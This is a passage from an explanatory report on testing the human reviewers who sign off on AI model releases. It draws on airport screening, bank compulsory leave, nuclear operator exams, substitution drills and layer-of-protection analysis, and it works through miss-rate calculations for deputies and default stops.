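| Skilled and average | 0.05 and 0.10 | About 430 |

If each reviewer were tested on only 20 planted faults, the average reviewer would match or beat the skilled one about 39% of the time. The weak reviewer would do so only about 2% of the time, so even a small test is useful for finding people who should not be in the post.

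Planted faults also need to be rare, because people search harder when they expect to find something. At the European airport, 2.9% of bags contained a planted image. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 1,200 reports to encounter 35 planted faults. This is feasible for someone who checks hundreds of outputs a week, such as the Anthropic reviewers who wrongly dismissed some valid warnings about training tasks, but impossible for an officer who rules on four releases a year. The company could give her a batch of practice reports instead, but she would know it was a test.

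### How planted faults can mislead

If the planted faults are too easy, everyone looks equally good. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports on 333 cabin baggage screeners who caught nearly all the planted items. Even after seven months, the correlation between their results on odd and even days was only 0.33. For 74 checked baggage screeners, who saw harder images, it was 0.70 after one month.

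A low correlation can therefore mean that the test is too easy, or that the screeners really are about equally good, as they should be if the safeguard is role-based. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores became more alike over the four years, and the average rose. Training and experience may have brought the weaker screeners up to standard, but the screeners may also have grown familiar with the images. The data could not separate these explanations.

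Judging people by their miss rates can also reward them for raising too many alarms. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin baggage screeners almost never raised an alarm on a bag without a planted image, while one raised an alarm on 19% of such bags. A company should therefore record how often each reviewer rejects a sound report as well as how often she passes a faulty one.

Staff may spot a planted fault because it looks out of place. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a study in which 83 screeners searched images from a large European airport. In about one image in six, the planted item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. The paper estimates that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The difference is small,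 but airport software has had decades of refinement. A fault pasted into a test report could stand out much more, for example because its figures disagree with a chart two pages later.

The most serious weakness of planted faults, which examinations share, is that somebody has to think of the fault first. An AI company has few real examples of the most dangerous faults to copy, so it would mostly measure how well people find known problems. A checklist or software can take over that part of the job most easily.

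### Two weeks away

After illegal activities had caused large trading losses, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) asked US banks to keep employees in sensitive posts away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The guidance is still in force, and another supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, recommends the same, according to BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?*. The reasoning is that most embezzlers have to be present constantly to hide their fraud.

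The bank first identifies its sensitive posts, such as those of traders and people who make wire transfers. While the holder of such a post is away, another employee does the daily work. The bank cuts off the absent person's remote access and forbids colleagues to carry out her instructions. The absence must be long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The Federal Reserve lets managers make exceptions, but managers must document each one and inform the internal auditors. Smaller banks may rotate staff between jobs instead.

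John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, an American bank owned by Allied Irish Banks, kept trading from his computer while on holiday, so nobody took over his work and saw what he had been hiding. The official investigation concluded that this had defeated the two-week holiday rule, according to a passage quoted by the journalist Bushe. Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002) recommended strict enforcement of the rule, with no remote access.

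Some evidence suggests that compulsory holidays work. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 frauds by an association of fraud examiners, lists refusing to take holidays as a warning sign. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* reports from the study that the median loss was 49% lower in organisations that had job rotation and compulsory holidays. But organisations with these rules probably have other good controls too, so the rules may explain only part of the difference.

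Compulsory leave could also reveal a lot about the posts of people who review AI models, even though they are more likely to miss faults than to steal. The stand-in may discover that engineers send the raw logs only because they like the regular reviewer, or that she has been correcting the same mistake in every report without telling anyone. A company could also have the stand-in re-read some of the reports the regular reviewer approved, without seeing her verdicts. If the two disagree, a third person has to find out who was right.

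But a two-week absence is too short to measure a miss probability. An officer who rules on four releases a year has only about a 15% chance of being away for one if the company picks the two weeks at random. The company could make sure the absence includes a release, but colleagues who know when the officer will return may put off any difficult decision until then.

### Examining the occupant again

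Federal regulations published in the eCFR require US reactor operators to keep proving that they can do their job. Each operator must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in every training cycle, which lasts at most two years. Operators must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months, and anyone who works fewer must spend at least 40 hours working under supervision before returning to normal duties. A similar rule for AI reviewers would cover a reviewer who has not read a full report for months because software now summarises the reports.

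A re-examination can remove weak reviewers with few questions. Suppose a company gives each reviewer 20 faulty reports mixed with sound ones and allows at most three misses. The skilled reviewer would pass 98% of the time, the average one 87% and the weak one 11%. The examination would hardly distinguish skilled reviewers from average ones, but it would keep most weak reviewers out of the post. The company would also need to limit how many sound reports a reviewer could refuse.

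People prepare for examinations, so the results show what they can do at their best rather than on an ordinary day. The regulations also require operators to practise particular emergencies every year, including steam generator leaks and the loss of feedwater. Half of the Halden crews were late on the harder version of the leak despite similar practice. An AI company that used the same kinds of fault every year would get high scores but learn little about how people would handle unfamiliar faults.

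A nuclear plant also has a conflict of interest, because it normally tests its own operators and loses staff if they fail. To limit this problem, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves the programme, can request copies of the tests, and can examine operators itself. Separate reactor rules in the eCFR also require plants to let the Commission's representatives attend. An AI company could ask an outside evaluator to set and mark its reviewers' examination.

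### Calling in the deputy without warning

A substitution drill simulates a sudden resignation, which, unlike most absences and examinations, gives people no time to prepare. Someone outside the review team picks a day at random and tells the deputy to take over at once. The regular reviewer can't answer questions. The deputy has to open the logs, read the report and, if necessary, block the release, while an observer notes where the process breaks down.

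Chemical plants use a related test, which is unannounced but given to regular staff. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) describes trials at three plants, where a supervisor, engineer or safety coordinator handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing a randomly chosen alarm. The operator passed by responding correctly before the time on the card ran out. Each test took 10 to 15 minutes.

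Testing every person on every task is practical when the tasks are short. Bridges and Clark give the example of a unit with 20 operators and 130 alarms, or 2,600 combinations. At ten minutes each, testing them all once a year would take about 430 hours, or 1% of the operators' working time. A release review can take days, so an AI company would have time for only a few drills.

A few drills may be enough to find faults in the role. One drill can reveal that the deputy's password doesn't open the logs, that the release software doesn't accept her signature, or that the release team ignores her and telephones the regular reviewer. These faults will recur until somebody fixes them. Estimating how likely the deputy is to miss a fault takes dozens of planted faults, as it does for anyone else.

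The drill is also risky if it uses a real release, because a weak deputy may approve a dangerous model. The company could hold the release until the regular reviewer has read the report too, or run the drill on a dummy release. But a deputy who guesses that the release is a dummy may worry less about refusing it, and she won't face the pressure of a real deadline. The cards had a similar limitation. Operators learned from them that an alarm had gone off, so the cards didn't test whether operators would have noticed it.

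### What an empty post costs

With results from these tests, a company can calculate how much it would lose when a reviewer is away. Let *v* be the share of reviews that fall due while the post is empty, *m* the reviewer's miss probability, and *c* the chance that a faulty report gets through during a vacancy. Then:

share of faulty reports released = (1 − *v*) × *m* + *v* × *c*

Suppose the post is empty for 20% of reviews. If nobody covers it and unreviewed models go ahead, *c* is 1. With a deputy, *c* is the deputy's miss probability. With a default stop, the report waits for the reviewer to return or for an equally good successor, so *c* equals *m*.

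| Arrangement | Calculation | Faulty reports released |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled reviewer, no cover | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 | 24% |
| Skilled reviewer, weak deputy | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 | 10% |
| Average reviewer, default stop | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 | 10% |
| Skilled reviewer, default stop | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 | 5% |
| Weak reviewer, default stop | 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.30 | 30% |

A skilled reviewer without cover lets through more than twice as many faults as an average reviewer with a default stop, and almost all of the skilled reviewer's faults get through while she is away. Even a weak deputy, whom the company would never choose for the post, removes more than half of the danger. But a weak reviewer with a default stop does worse than a skilled one without cover, so the stop can't make up for a reviewer who is too weak.

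If no one covers her absences, the skilled reviewer does worse than the average reviewer with a default stop once her post is empty for more than about 5% of reviews. If reviews are spread evenly over the year, that is less than three weeks, which an ordinary summer holiday could use up.

These figures are based on the assumptions that faults are as common during a vacancy as at other times, that nobody overrides the stop, and that the reviewer is as careful as usual when she returns. The last assumption is doubtful, because she may come back to overdue reports and impatient managers. The formula also gives every serious fault the same weight, although some may be far more harmful than others.

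A default stop also causes delay. If the post is empty for about ten weeks in a row each year, a fifth of the time, a report that falls due in that period waits five weeks on average. Suppose the company produces 100 reports over several years and ten have a serious fault. Compared with having no cover, the skilled reviewer's default stop prevents about two bad releases and causes about 100 weeks of delay in total, or about a year for each one prevented. The stop is therefore worthwhile if a bad release would do more harm than delaying one model by a year, which seems likely for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and unlikely for a minor update to a spelling checker. A weak deputy prevents between one and two bad releases with no delay. A company can also combine the two, so that a deputy does the reviews and the stop applies only if both the reviewer and the deputy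 are away.

### When does a person count as a layer of protection?

Engineers in the chemical industry use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) to decide how much credit to give a human safeguard. The method estimates the risk of an accident from how often something goes wrong and how likely each layer of protection is to fail. An operator who responds to an alarm can count as one layer, normally with a failure probability of 0.1. Some companies claim this figure because they have a written procedure and a training programme. Bridges and Clark reject this justification and set four conditions that the company must meet, document and audit.

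| Condition | For an operator who responds to an alarm | For a release reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Is not in the workgroup whose mistake caused the problem | Is outside the test team and can check its evidence against raw logs |
| Capability | Can diagnose the problem and act before the accident happens | Has the time and knowledge to find a fault, and the power to block the release |
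| Upkeep | Practises the response, typically once a year | Regularly reads full reports and practises on faulty ones |
| Validation | Tests or other evidence support the claimed failure rate | Planted faults give a miss rate for the reviewer and the deputy |

Their standard of independence is strict. Neither a worker's colleagues in the same group nor their supervisor can count as protection against that worker's mistakes, because people who work together soon come to trust each other. Even maintenance and operations staff are usually too close. Checkers must share no staff with the people they check and must have an incentive to find and report mistakes, and audits must show that they act independently. A release reviewer who used to work in the test team and still has lunch with its members every day might well fail this standard.

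Bridges and Clark expect a failure probability of about 0.05 under the best conditions, but they would normally round it up to 0.1. The method would therefore give the skilled reviewer in the invented example no more credit than the average one. This rounding is crude, but it keeps a company from basing its safety case on someone who may leave next year.

Validation is the hardest condition for a release review to meet. To be 95% confident that a reviewer misses fewer than 10% of faults, a company would need her to catch all of 29 planted faults. Even the skilled reviewer would manage this only about 23% of the time. A test that allowed a few misses would need more planted faults. Bridges and Clark let plants save time by grouping similar alarms and testing the response to just one in each group. Such grouping is risky for AI models, because a reviewer who is good at spotting flaws in tests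 of hacking ability may know little about biology.

The failure probability of 0.1 is also a rule of thumb for people who respond to an alarm. A release reviewer usually has no alarm and has to notice by herself that something is wrong or missing. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages had no alarm either, and they missed about 70% of the errors. An AI company that assumed 0.1 for its reviewers without testing them could be wrong by a factor of seven.
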